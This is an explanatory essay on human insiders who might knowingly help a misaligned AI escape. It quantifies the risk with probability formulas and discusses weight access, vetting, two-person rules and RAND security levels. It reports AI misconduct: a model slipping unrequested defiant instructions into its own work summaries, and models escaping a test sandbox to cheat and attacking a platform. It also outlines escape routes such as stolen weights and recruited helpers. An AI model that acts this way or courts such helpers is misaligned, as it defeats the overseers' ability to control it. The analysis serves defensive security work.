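# Why a misaligned AI would need only a few skilled human sympathizers

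## What the claim says and whom it concerns

Some people would knowingly help an artificial intelligence (AI) that acted against human interests. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much danger these sympathizers add. One view is that the danger depends mainly on how many of them have access to the files that make up the system, the machines it runs on, or a laboratory or power station it could use, and much less on how common sympathizers are in the population. Even if millions of people admired a rogue AI, nearly all of them could do no more for it than argue its case, vote or send money, while a handful with this access could give it things the rest could not.

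The two quantities are connected because the people with access come from the general population, but those people are not a random sample of it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary on moral views inside AI companies, describes employees' beliefs as far from representative of the public's. A national poll could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate sympathy in the small group that matters here.

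The idea dates back to at least 2023, when a British government paper imagined someone giving an AI the goal of self-preservation, after which the AI might break out of its restraints. According to Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, the culprit could be a terrorist bent on destruction or an "AI sympathizer" who regards advanced machines as a stage of evolution. Gizmodo considered this highly unlikely with the technology of the time.

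### The AI, and what it would need from people

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defines alignment as the process of keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour in line with human values and intentions. Misalignment requires neither consciousness nor malice. In September 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that, when summarising its unfinished work so it could resume later, added instructions unrelated to the task. Zee News' *Rebellion or going rogue?* counts 27 such summaries. One contained the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments." OpenAI classed the behaviour as misalignment, and its disclosure contains no evidence that the model was conscious or had decided to break away.

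The claim concerns an AI system whose aims are both unintended and ambitious. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* explains why such a system would come into conflict with people. Whatever its aim, the system is more likely to achieve it if nobody can switch it off, and control over the world would be useful for almost any aim.

Human help becomes valuable here because an escape needs both a copy of the model and hardware to run it. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The UK Government compares them to dials that training adjusts until the model makes good predictions or decisions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model if they also have enough compute, which means the specialized chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI models. A thief with only a laptop could do little with the weights of a large model. A developer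 can shut down the copy in its own data centre, but it cannot shut down a copy on somebody else's chips and may not know that the copy exists.

The claim also concerns people who control laboratories and infrastructure, because a model that exists only on computers has limited means of acting on the physical world. According to the UK Government paper, a loss of control could become catastrophic only if AI systems were to "be given or gain" some control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones. Much of the debate about AI risk is about how AI systems might gain that control themselves, while the claim about sympathizers is about people giving it to them, which only people who already have it can do.

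Such people are mostly insiders, meaning people with authorized access to an organization's systems, sites or materials. They include well-known researchers as well as system administrators, contractors and the technicians who replace broken parts in a data centre. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides the usual protections into screening before an organization trusts people and monitoring after it grants them access, both of which depend on groundwork such as governance. For sympathizers, monitoring probably matters more. A person can pass every check on joining and come round to the AI's side three years later, after working with it every day. Even if they already sympathized when they joined, a search of criminal or financial records would not have shown it.

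*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, finds no meaningful interplay between the study of insiders and the study of AI. It and the RUSI article are mainly concerned with AI systems that might themselves behave like disloyal employees. In what follows, an insider is always a human being. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has also begun to look at risks from AI systems themselves. The House of Lords Library quotes its director general, Ken McCallum, who in October 2025 listed AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control" among potential future risks, while adding that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. The claim combines the worry about insiders with the worry about AI evading control, because it concerns people with authorized access who want the AI to escape.

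### Sympathizers, helpers and unwitting helpers

A sympathizer is a person who knows that an AI's aims conflict with human control or survival and wants it to succeed or go free. The motive can be anything. Some might believe on philosophical grounds that AI deserves to inherit the world. Others might have grown fond of a particular system and care little about its aims. Gizmodo's terrorist also qualifies if he understands what the AI would do and wants it loose for that reason.

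A helper is a sympathizer who acts on the AI's behalf. Most sympathizers never do, because acting on such an extreme opinion could end their careers and perhaps send them to prison, while merely holding it carries very little risk. The number of sympathizers is therefore at best an upper limit on the number of helpers.

An unwitting helper serves the AI because of payment, deception or pressure, without siding with it. The plainest example is a contractor who takes a job by email and never learns that the client is an AI. The label is a little loose, since it also covers someone who suspects the truth but takes the job for the money. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which an AI gains power by helping "a portfolio of human proxies" take over a nation. Politicians who accept that kind of backing are also helpers of this kind, because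 they want office and may have no view on the future of machines.

The claim covers sympathizers and knowing helpers. It leaves out unwitting helpers because their supply depends on the AI's money and skill at deception, and would be much the same if nobody wished the AI well. Unwitting helpers are also less reliable, because they may stop helping once they find out whom they are working for. A helper who knows the truth and approves can keep a secret and volunteer information that the AI would not have known to ask for.

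The claim also excludes ordinary spies and saboteurs, even though they use the same access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* raises the possibility of a malicious insider who hijacks a well-behaved AI so that it hands its own weights to a foreign government. In that case the AI is not misaligned and the insider is loyal to a state. Such cases can help show how often guarded access fails, but they have no bearing on how many people would side with an AI.

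The hardest people to classify are those who think an AI would govern better than humans do. AI Frontiers describes a situation in which the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Some utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing for all sentient beings (including AIs, if they can feel), might disagree so strongly that they release AIs capable of taking over. Even if they hoped humanity would survive, they would count as helpers here because they would know that the release could end human control. An employee who releases the same system believing it will stay obedient is an unwitting helper. Many people would presumably fall between these two cases, only half aware of the risk, which is one reason to distrust any precise count of helpers.

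### Influence and access

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by the author David A. Price about prominent people in AI who are untroubled by that prospect. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's article on the essay for the website Futurism, includes the best short statement of the claim, from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. Lanier thinks few people hold the belief, "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

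The long extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* shows the basis for the remark. Price wondered how common the idea was and asked Lanier, who said from experience that such sentiments were a staple of conversation among AI researchers at dinners and parties. Lanier is a researcher at Microsoft, though not a spokesman for it, so he is well placed to hear this sort of talk. But his remark is one person's impression, and people say things at parties that they would never act on. Price's description of the idea as a "niche position" with some influential believers is consistent with Lanier's account but gives no number.

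What Lanier said also falls short of the claim, because the claim requires sympathizers with access, and influence doesn't guarantee access. The most distinguished successionist in Price's essay is Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Landymore points out that Sutton neither runs a big technology firm nor designs its models. He may well affect what a generation of researchers thinks, which could matter a great deal in the long run, but that doesn't give him access to any company's model weights. A night-shift administrator unknown outside the company might be able to copy them. Sutton's stated opinion is also conditional. He thinks it would be "OK" for humanity to go if humanity were really holding the universe back. Someone can believe that and still be horrified at the idea of letting a particular misaligned system out now.

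The AI Frontiers commentary comes closer to the claim, calling the influence of utilitarian thinking in the AI industry a "severe insider threat". It partly concerns senior people, who can have both influence and access. An executive who can approve a release doesn't need to steal anything or hide from a monitor. The commentary's evidence about named individuals is weaker than the phrase "severe insider threat" suggests. Much of it consists of personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings, and the commentary acknowledges that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction.

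### A chain of five factors

The claim becomes easier to test as a chain of five quantities.

1. How many people have access. Organizations can work this out, roughly, from their own records of who may open which file or which door. It is the best measured of the five, although companies publish little about it, and records can miss people, such as a former contractor whose permissions nobody withdrew.
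2. What share of them sympathize. This is largely guesswork. AI Frontiers cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 5% of AI professionals accept human extinction on one ground and about 10% on another, but these are one person's estimates, and they are for the profession as a whole.
3. What share of those sympathizers act without anyone catching them. The evidence here is indirect. It comes from base rates, meaning how often something has happened in a comparable group, and the comparable group is employees who spied, leaked or sabotaged for other causes. Known cases are mostly failures, since the people who got away with it seldom enter the records.
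4. How many of them must act together. Rules settle part of this. Under a two-person rule, at least two authorized people must approve or carry out a sensitive act, so a lone helper has to recruit a colleague or find a way round. An organization can look up its own rule easily enough. Whether tired staff follow it is harder to establish.
5. What their help achieves. This is the least certain factor, because it depends on how capable the AI is, how fast defenders respond and what the AI could have done anyway. Only the difference that the helpers make should count.

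The first three factors multiply to give an expected number of active helpers. The fourth is the threshold that number must reach, and the fifth determines how bad things are if it does. Surveys of the general public bear only on the second factor, and not very directly. If the second, third and fifth factors could each be off tenfold, the final answer could be off a thousandfold, and a careful count of the people with access would not reduce that error.

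One objection to the claim is that a capable AI needs no sympathizers, because it can break out and gather resources by itself. The opposite objection is that a few sympathizers are not enough, because one disloyal employee would have to get past too many colleagues and safeguards to cause a catastrophe.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the first reply. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. According to Transformer, the models had escaped from an isolated test environment to cheat on a test, and no malicious insider took part. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Franzen reports the warning in *Why I'm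 not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) but is more afraid of people who use AI to hurt others. Even if Amodei is right, an AI that controlled every networked computer would still need people or robots for work that can't be done over a network.

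## Why the number of people with access matters more than the share

Suppose n people have a particular kind of access and each has a probability p of becoming an active helper. That probability combines two factors from the chain, sympathy and action. If 10% of the group sympathized and 1% of the sympathizers acted without being caught, p would be 0.1%. The group would contain n × p helpers on average, so a thousand people would include one.

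An average of one doesn't guarantee that there is one. Some groups of a thousand would have two or three helpers and others none. The easiest way to find the chance of at least one is to work out the chance of none and subtract it from 1. Each person stays out of it with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that all n stay out of it is (1 − p)^n, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one helper is therefore

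1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of being a sympathizer, the chance of at least one sympathizer is 63% among a thousand people and 5% among fifty. If each person's chance is 1%, the figure for fifty people is 39%.

| People with access (n) | Chance that each helps (p) | Average number of helpers (np) | At least one helper | At least two helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
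| 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who mean well. It considers several people who can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and who judge independently whether it would do good. In one example, the step is harmful and each person has about a 16% chance of misjudging it. With only four such people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%. Some sympathizers would also mean well, because they would sincerely believe that freeing an AI was right. The more people who can act on such a belief, the more likely it is that at least one of them holds it strongly enough to act.

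### Which share the claim is about

When p is small, doubling the number of people with access (n) raises the risk by almost exactly as much as doubling p. The formula therefore gives no reason to think that the number of people with access matters more than sympathy among them. It leaves out the share of sympathizers in the population at large, because people without access add nothing to np.

*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) describes a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have a button that would destroy civilization, and each of them has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. Those 500 are only 0.000005% of humanity, but the chance that at least one of them presses a button within the decade is 99%. The calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent of the others', which is more plausible for accidents, Torres's subject, than for deliberate acts.

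The number of people with access, n, is also easier to change than the share who would help, p. A company can withdraw permissions from half its staff in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to halve sympathy. The effect of halving p also depends on how large np already is. With fifty people, cutting p from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance of at least one helper from 39% to 22%. With a thousand people, the same cut leaves it above 99%. Once a group is almost certain to contain a helper, moderate changes in opinion or cuts in headcount make very little difference to that chance.

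### From one helper to several

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that when many actors have access to a dangerous technology, "it only takes one individual" to cause devastation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has nearly the same sentence but softens the claim with "might". Both works are about people who use AI as a weapon, but the same reasoning applies to people who serve an AI's aims. It holds only where one person can do the damage alone, which a two-person rule is meant to prevent.

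The chance of exactly j helpers is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. The chance of at least k helpers is 1 minus the sum of the chances of 0 through k − 1 helpers. For fifty people with p = 1%, the chance of no helper is 60.5% and the chance of exactly one is 30.6%, which leaves about 9% for two or more.

Now take two particular people out of the fifty, say the two administrators on duty tonight. The chance that both are helpers is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which is roughly 900 times smaller than 9%. The gap is so wide because fifty people form 1,225 different pairs, and "any two" counts a success in any of them. (Multiplying 1,225 by 1 in 10,000 gives 12%, slightly too much, because a group with three helpers contains three pairs of helpers and so gets counted three times.)

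A two-person rule is therefore much stronger when the pairs are assigned than when a helper can choose a partner, but the benefit shrinks over time if the pairs keep changing. If the roster draws a random pair from the fifty people each night, two helpers among them would be paired once every 1,225 nights on average, or a little over three years. A helper who can choose a partner doesn't have to wait, but has to find the other helper first, and asking the wrong colleague could end the attempt.

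Requiring two people also makes p more important. Halving p from 1% to 0.5% cuts the chance of at least one helper among the fifty by a bit less than half, but it cuts the chance of at least two from 9% to under 3%.

### When people do not decide independently

These figures all assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful for people who work together, since whatever wins over one of them could well win over others. They may have attended the same few universities, got their jobs through friends who already worked there, or read the same essays about the future of AI. If they all use the same AI system, it could also make the same appeal to each of them.

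Suppose ten companies each have fifty people with access. At nine of them, nobody would help a misaligned AI. At the tenth, a sympathetic subculture has formed, and each person has a 10% chance of helping. An outsider who doesn't know which company is which would put the average p at 1%. The table compares a company picked at random from these ten with a company where each of the fifty people has an independent 1% chance of helping.

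| Outcome among fifty people | Independent, p = 1% | Clustered, average p = 1% (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 61% | 90% |
| At least one | 39% | 10% |
| At least two | 9% | 10% |
| At least three | 1% | 9% |
| Two particular people both help | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Clustering makes it much more likely that a company has no helper. But if a company does have one, there is a 97% chance that it has another, compared with 23% under independence. Clustering therefore lowers the risk where a single helper could do the damage, but weakens safeguards that rely on a second person to say no. The example is extreme, and a real workplace would presumably fall somewhere between the two columns.

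Conspiracies among insiders are common enough to take seriously. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database of insider crimes in which groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes. It also describes the murder of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. In June 1984 she ordered an operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused. That October two of them, one a personal favourite and the other a recent addition, killed her together. The operation had presumably given both men a motive, and a shared cause like this can sharply raise the probability of betrayal for several people at once. The 10% figure is weaker evidence of such clustering, because some conspirators may have recruited partners who would never have acted alone. This distinction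 hardly matters to a defender, since the second person fails to stop the first in either case.

Another assumption is that p stays the same when n changes. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, doubted this in an interview with Stanford News (2017). About 5.1 million Americans held security clearances in 2014, and Sagan argued that when more people need clearances, vetting often becomes less reliable. If so, doubling n more than doubles np. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan built a similar effect into a computer simulation of a guard force. Hiring outpaces the organization's ability to supervise its guards, so each guard becomes more likely to be an infiltrator. In the simulation, security improves at first, then gets worse before it reaches the level the managers wanted. The simulation uses assumed numbers, however, and nobody has good data on how strong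 the effect is.

A larger team can also improve security. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agrees that hurried hiring can weaken background checks, but points out that a very small team may not have enough people to run a two-person rule. An organization that cuts access from fifty people to three might leave one person alone in the room at night. If each person has a 1% chance of being willing to help the AI, the cut lowers the chance of having at least one helper from 39% to 3%, but that helper would no longer need a partner. With fifty people and a two-person rule, the AI would need two helpers, and the chance of having at least two is 9%. The smaller team is therefore still safer in this case, but the risk falls by only about two-thirds while the headcount falls by 94%.

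### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

The best-known version of this reasoning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would happen if a new technology made mass destruction easy. Most people would never use it, but human motives vary so much that a few would. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who would do things that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. They are dangerous only if they are also empowered actors, his term for people able to use the technology. If one in a million actors would choose destruction and only a handful have the means, the risk is small. If everyone on Earth has the means, the same rate gives about 8,000 people who would choose destruction.

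Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from such a technology by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to bring down civilization. It might take one, if a single person could release something that killed billions, or it might take hundreds of people each destroying a city. If the plausible answers are spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, halving the residual moves it by about a third of one power of ten, which is only 5% to 10% of that range.

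Bostrom makes an exception for technologies that are still hard to use. While only specialists in a certain type of laboratory have the means, screening applicants more closely could make a real difference. AI currently looks more like this exception than his main case, since few people have access to the weights of the most capable models compared with the public. The formula supports the exception, because when np is well below one, halving p nearly halves the risk. So someone who accepts Bostrom's argument for widespread technologies should still care about opinion inside an AI company. The pool of potential helpers there is also wider than his residual, because a sympathizer need not want anybody to die.

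### Sotos's model

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, adds time to the formula. John Sotos, a physician, wanted to know how long a civilization lasts once many people are able to end it. He uses E for the number of people or groups with that ability and P for the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. The probability that civilization survives for y years is

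C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

This is the earlier formula for the chance of no helper, with person-years in place of people. Setting it to one half and solving for y gives a median lifetime of about 0.7 / (E × P), and the mean lifetime is always below 1 / (E × P). Doubling either E, the number of capable people, or P, their yearly chance of acting, therefore halves a civilization's expected lifetime.

Sotos estimated that about two people could end civilization when he wrote, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He then imagined a million people in hospitals around the world engineering viruses to treat patients. If all of them gained access to a technique for ending civilization, and each had only a one in a billion chance per year of using it, civilization's median lifetime would be about 700 years. The chance of disaster in the first ten years would be 1%.

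The model makes the strong assumptions that the actors are independent and all have the same P, that E and P stay constant over time, and that the first attempt always succeeds. The last assumption fits AI helpers worst, because an insider's attempt can fail, and even a successful theft of model weights doesn't by itself end civilization. For helpers, the formula gives the time until somebody first acts, not how much damage follows. A yearly risk that looks negligible for one person adds up across many people if their access stays open for long enough. If fifty people each have a 0.1% chance per year of helping, the median time until the first act is about 14 years, and the chance that at least one of them acts within ten years is 39%.

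Sotos also says that his lifetimes are a best case, because letting P vary around the same average would make them shorter. That is correct if people differ in fixed ways and still act independently. Suppose one person out of fifty has a 50% chance of helping and the other 49 have none. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a helper is 50% instead of 39%. His claim is wrong if the uncertainty is about something everyone shares. In the ten-company example, the average was also 1%, but the chance of a helper fell to 10%. A spread in p can therefore raise or lower the risk, and the average alone is not enough to tell which.

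### If almost nobody with access would help

The argument fails if p, the share of people with access who would help the AI, is close enough to zero. To keep the chance of any helper below 1%, p must be under about 1 in 5,000 for a group of fifty and under about 1 in 100,000 for a group of a thousand. These rates are low but not absurd. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable part of the apocalyptic residual. If one person in a million would help an AI, the chance of finding a helper among fifty people with access would be 1 in 20,000, which is too small to be worth worrying about.

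Bostrom is confident that the residual isn't empty because very large populations are so varied, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a group of fifty. Those fifty are not a random sample of the public, so even if a national poll found a rate of 1%, the number of them willing to help could be zero or five.

A clean record is also weak evidence in a small group. *Missing data as data* explains the rule of three, a rule of thumb from medical statistics. If an event has not happened to any of n people, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. For fifty people with no known helper, that upper limit is 6%. If the rate were 6%, another fifty people like them would have a 95% chance of including at least one helper. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, an organization would need a clean record from 3,000 comparable people, and it would have to be sure it knew of any help they had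 given. Bunn and Sagan also warn managers never to assume that screening and monitoring are completely effective, partly because many insiders in the cases they reviewed turned to crime only after years in the job.

So a small company's own history provides too little data to show either that p is low enough to ignore or that it is high.

### What the wider population still affects

The danger depends on what the people with access are like as well as on how many there are. Torres illustrates this with a thought experiment about two worlds. In one, nearly everyone can reach weapons that could destroy civilization, but everyone is peaceful. In the other, there is a single such weapon and only a quarter of the population can reach it, but the people are psychopaths. The second world is clearly more dangerous.

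Opinion in the wider population matters because next year's employees are this year's students and job applicants. If sympathy for AI spreads among them, the share of sympathizers inside organizations will rise unless screening gets better at detecting them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalization. Bostrom's estimate of 5% or 10% suggests a modest benefit when the means of destruction are everywhere. The benefit could be considerably larger in a field that recruits from a narrow pool and gives few people access.

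The share of people who sympathize with AI systems also affects politics. A government may hesitate to shut down an AI system that millions of voters regard as a person, or to prosecute the employee who helped it escape. If sympathizers were numerous enough, they could openly get laws passed that gave AI systems more freedom, and the number of secret helpers would then hardly matter. Sympathizers can do all of this without access, so the claim that access matters more than the share holds for covert help but applies much less to slow political change.

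Ordinary colleagues are an important defence, and the same formula applies to them. If ten people notice a helper behaving oddly and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.1%. If sympathy or indifference lowers each person's chance of reporting to 20%, the chance that nobody does rises to about 11%. Bunn and Sagan describe a man who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and spoke to fellow union members about a coming holy war. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did.

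## How many people hold the access, and how many must act together

An AI company's total number of employees is far too large to use for n, although it is the easiest figure to find. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to offer shares to the public. If each of them had a 0.1% chance of helping a misaligned AI, the company would have about five helpers on average. But an employee who sells subscriptions probably has no more access to the model weights than the public does, and could do little for the AI.

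The total does show how quickly the pool of insiders is changing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* puts the workforce at about 940 at the end of 2024. Even if none of them had left, more than four-fifths of the employees in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. Managers have had little time to get to know these newer employees, and a company that hires this fast may struggle to vet people properly, as Sagan argued about security clearances.

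OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. The Financial Times reported the plan, citing two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it. The research institute Epoch AI warns that AI companies' staff counts are hard to verify and may be months old when published. Errors of that size hardly matter here, because n changes far more when we count only the people who can reach the weights instead of the whole staff.

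### What different employees can reach

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers count their employees and contractors separately by what each can do with a model. Some can only send it requests and read its answers. Others can fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Presumably the fewest have access to the weights. The count would also cover people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which seems sensible because a company may guard a retired model less carefully.

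Even insiders with the lowest level of access can use models that the public can't. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. For testing, developers also keep versions without the usual safety filters, and Delaney and colleagues want a separate count of the people who can use those. A helper who could only use such a model might tell it about the company's plans or run errands for it. A helper who could also fine-tune it might be able to undo some of the training that made it obedient. In both cases the company could still shut the model down.

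The recommendations on insiders go beyond what companies now do. Delaney and colleagues also advise developers to share this material with regulators confidentially, because details of the defences could help a malicious employee. California and New York already require frontier developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, but neither state sets a minimum standard for those plans. The public may therefore never see the counts, even if every developer prepares them.

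Two rough guesses of how many people have such access at Anthropic come from an online argument about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the security the company promises for increasingly dangerous models. The 2025 version counts an insider as "sophisticated" if that person has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, had assumed that this meant 50 to 100 people. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic seemed to defend a broader reading that included staff at cloud companies, and Habryka guessed that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought that Anthropic's own insiders would outnumber those outside it.

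The table applies the formula for independent decisions to these guesses. The 0.1% chance per person is invented.

| Group | People (n) | Average number of helpers | At least one helper | At least two helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Anthropic employees | 5,300 | 5.3 | 99.5% | 97% |
| Broad reading, high guess | 3,000 | 3 | 95% | 80% |
| Broad reading, low guess | 2,000 | 2 | 86% | 59% |
| Narrow reading, high guess | 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% |
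| Narrow reading, low guess | 50 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% |

Both guesses concern the same company at the same time, yet the chance of at least one helper ranges from 5% to 95%. The disagreement is partly about what "access" means. Karnofsky pointed out that people with authorized access to something may still be unable to take it away. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, explains how a company can arrange this. Most work with a model doesn't require free access to read its weights, so staff can use software that runs the model but makes the weights difficult to copy. Habryka was worried about people who have no authorization but can physically reach the machines. A list of permissions would include only the first group, even though the second might be the only one able to take a copy.

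### The companies that host the models

Anthropic rents much of its compute, and every company that hosts a copy of a model adds its own administrators, technicians and executives to the people who might reach the weights. The Wall Street Journal's account of Anthropic's draft prospectus, which thezvi quotes, lists commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting chips from two smaller firms, Nscale and Lambda. Given these contracts, some people outside Anthropic could probably reach the weights, though the contracts don't show how many.

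Anthropic's Claude models were available in so many cloud regions by late 2025 that Habryka inferred that copies of their weights were stored in many ordinary data centres. The worry was that a senior executive at a cloud company might order the theft of the weights for commercial reasons. A sympathizer in the same job would have the same opportunities to help an AI. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in all its cloud environments, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

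Confidential computing could remove many of these people from n while they keep their jobs. It uses special hardware to protect data during processing, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read the data. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected rankings from more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, who placed confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures. The technique is not yet routine. When Habryka wrote, data centres had not adopted most of the measures that Anthropic recommended in its own paper on the subject.

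In laboratories and infrastructure, too, more people have access than could do serious harm alone. In the United States, anyone who handles the pathogens the federal government lists as most dangerous needs individual approval under the Federal Select Agent Program, including an FBI check. But some approved people presumably lack the skill to misuse a sample, and others never work without a colleague in the room. A control room operator at a power or water company can act only while on shift, and automatic safety equipment may limit the damage from a wrong command.

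### People who could do it alone

For a threat that needs only one helper, n should be the number of people who could each provide enough help alone. Job titles are a poor guide to who these people are. An administrator who cannot open the weights should still be counted if she can grant that permission to any account, including her own. A famous scientist who uses the model every day should be left out if the only access is through a restricted interface.

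Mistakes can also add to the number of people who could act alone. A contractor may still have a permission that everyone thinks has expired, or a temporary shortcut from a busy week may still work a year later. An organization would presumably close any gap it knew about, so its count of people who could act alone is likely to be too low. It can find some of the gaps by paying outsiders to look for them. The security programme that RAND recommends for defending against insiders includes tests by an elite external team with access to the company's designs and code.

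Secrecy makes the group even harder to measure from outside. A published list of these people would help a foreign intelligence service, and might help a misaligned AI looking for somebody to befriend. An attacker could infer something about how strict the controls are from the total alone. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a company has five such people or five hundred.

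### RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND set out five security levels for protecting model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the strongest attackers a system should be able to stop and the minimum measures needed to stop them.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic limits on access and a log of who used it |
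| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | More logging, but insiders are outside the threat model |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, approval by several people, close monitoring |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Occasional integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors and other influential people |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation of the weights |

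The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for stopping sympathizers. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2, so a company could meet every requirement of that level and still be highly vulnerable to one. Level 3 reduces n in the formula, the number of people with authorized access. It also raises k, the number who must act together, because sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Finally, it requires two independent layers of security, so a helper who gets past one must still get past the other.

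Level 3 is within reach of most leading developers. Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could reach level 3 in about a year, and level 4 in two or three years, with private money. Level 5 would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. Some of those who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit if they followed the advice. They disclose this, and their estimates for levels 3 and 4 are more encouraging than one would expect from people trying to win business.

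These levels build on older rules for protecting valuable things from the people who look after them. Least access gives each person only the permissions their job requires. Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody controls all of it. For example, the engineer who writes a change to the security software cannot also approve it. A two-person rule goes further by requiring two people for even a single act, and it works best when somebody else assigns the pairs.

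All of these rules slow people down. Suppose fifty researchers each make two requests a day that need a colleague's approval, and each approval takes five minutes. The approvals would take more than eight hours a day, about one full-time employee's work. A company with thousands of staff can spare that time, but the interruptions may annoy people more than you'd expect from the time lost. Someone who has approved 400 harmless requests in a row will probably not read the next one very carefully, and a helper needs only one such colleague to get a harmful request approved.

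According to RAND, companies would have to give up significantly more productivity and convenience at level 4 than at the levels below. Protecting the ideas behind a model is harder still, because researchers carry them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing research into compartments so that fewer people understand all of it. Its strictest levels might involve isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company could reasonably guard its weights more tightly than its ideas, since a misaligned AI that wants to run elsewhere needs its weights much more than a description of how the company trained it.

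### Vetting people who might side with an AI

Vetting is meant to reduce p, the chance that a given person helps the AI, by keeping risky people away from sensitive work. Commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues want AI companies to borrow from government investigations for security clearances, which cover a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may include a polygraph test. They propose that companies require a higher clearance for more sensitive work, and repeat the checks periodically or when someone's access changes significantly.

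These investigations are good at finding people whom a foreign government could bribe, blackmail or recruit, but they would probably miss many sympathizers. Gekker and colleagues mention ideology as a possible motive, but none of the checks they list covers what someone thinks about AI replacing or ruling humanity. Social media posts or a direct question might reveal a sympathizer. But a committed helper would lie when asked, and an honest applicant who finds successionism interesting as philosophy might lose the job. A company that turned away everyone with unusual opinions about machine minds could lose good researchers who would never free one.

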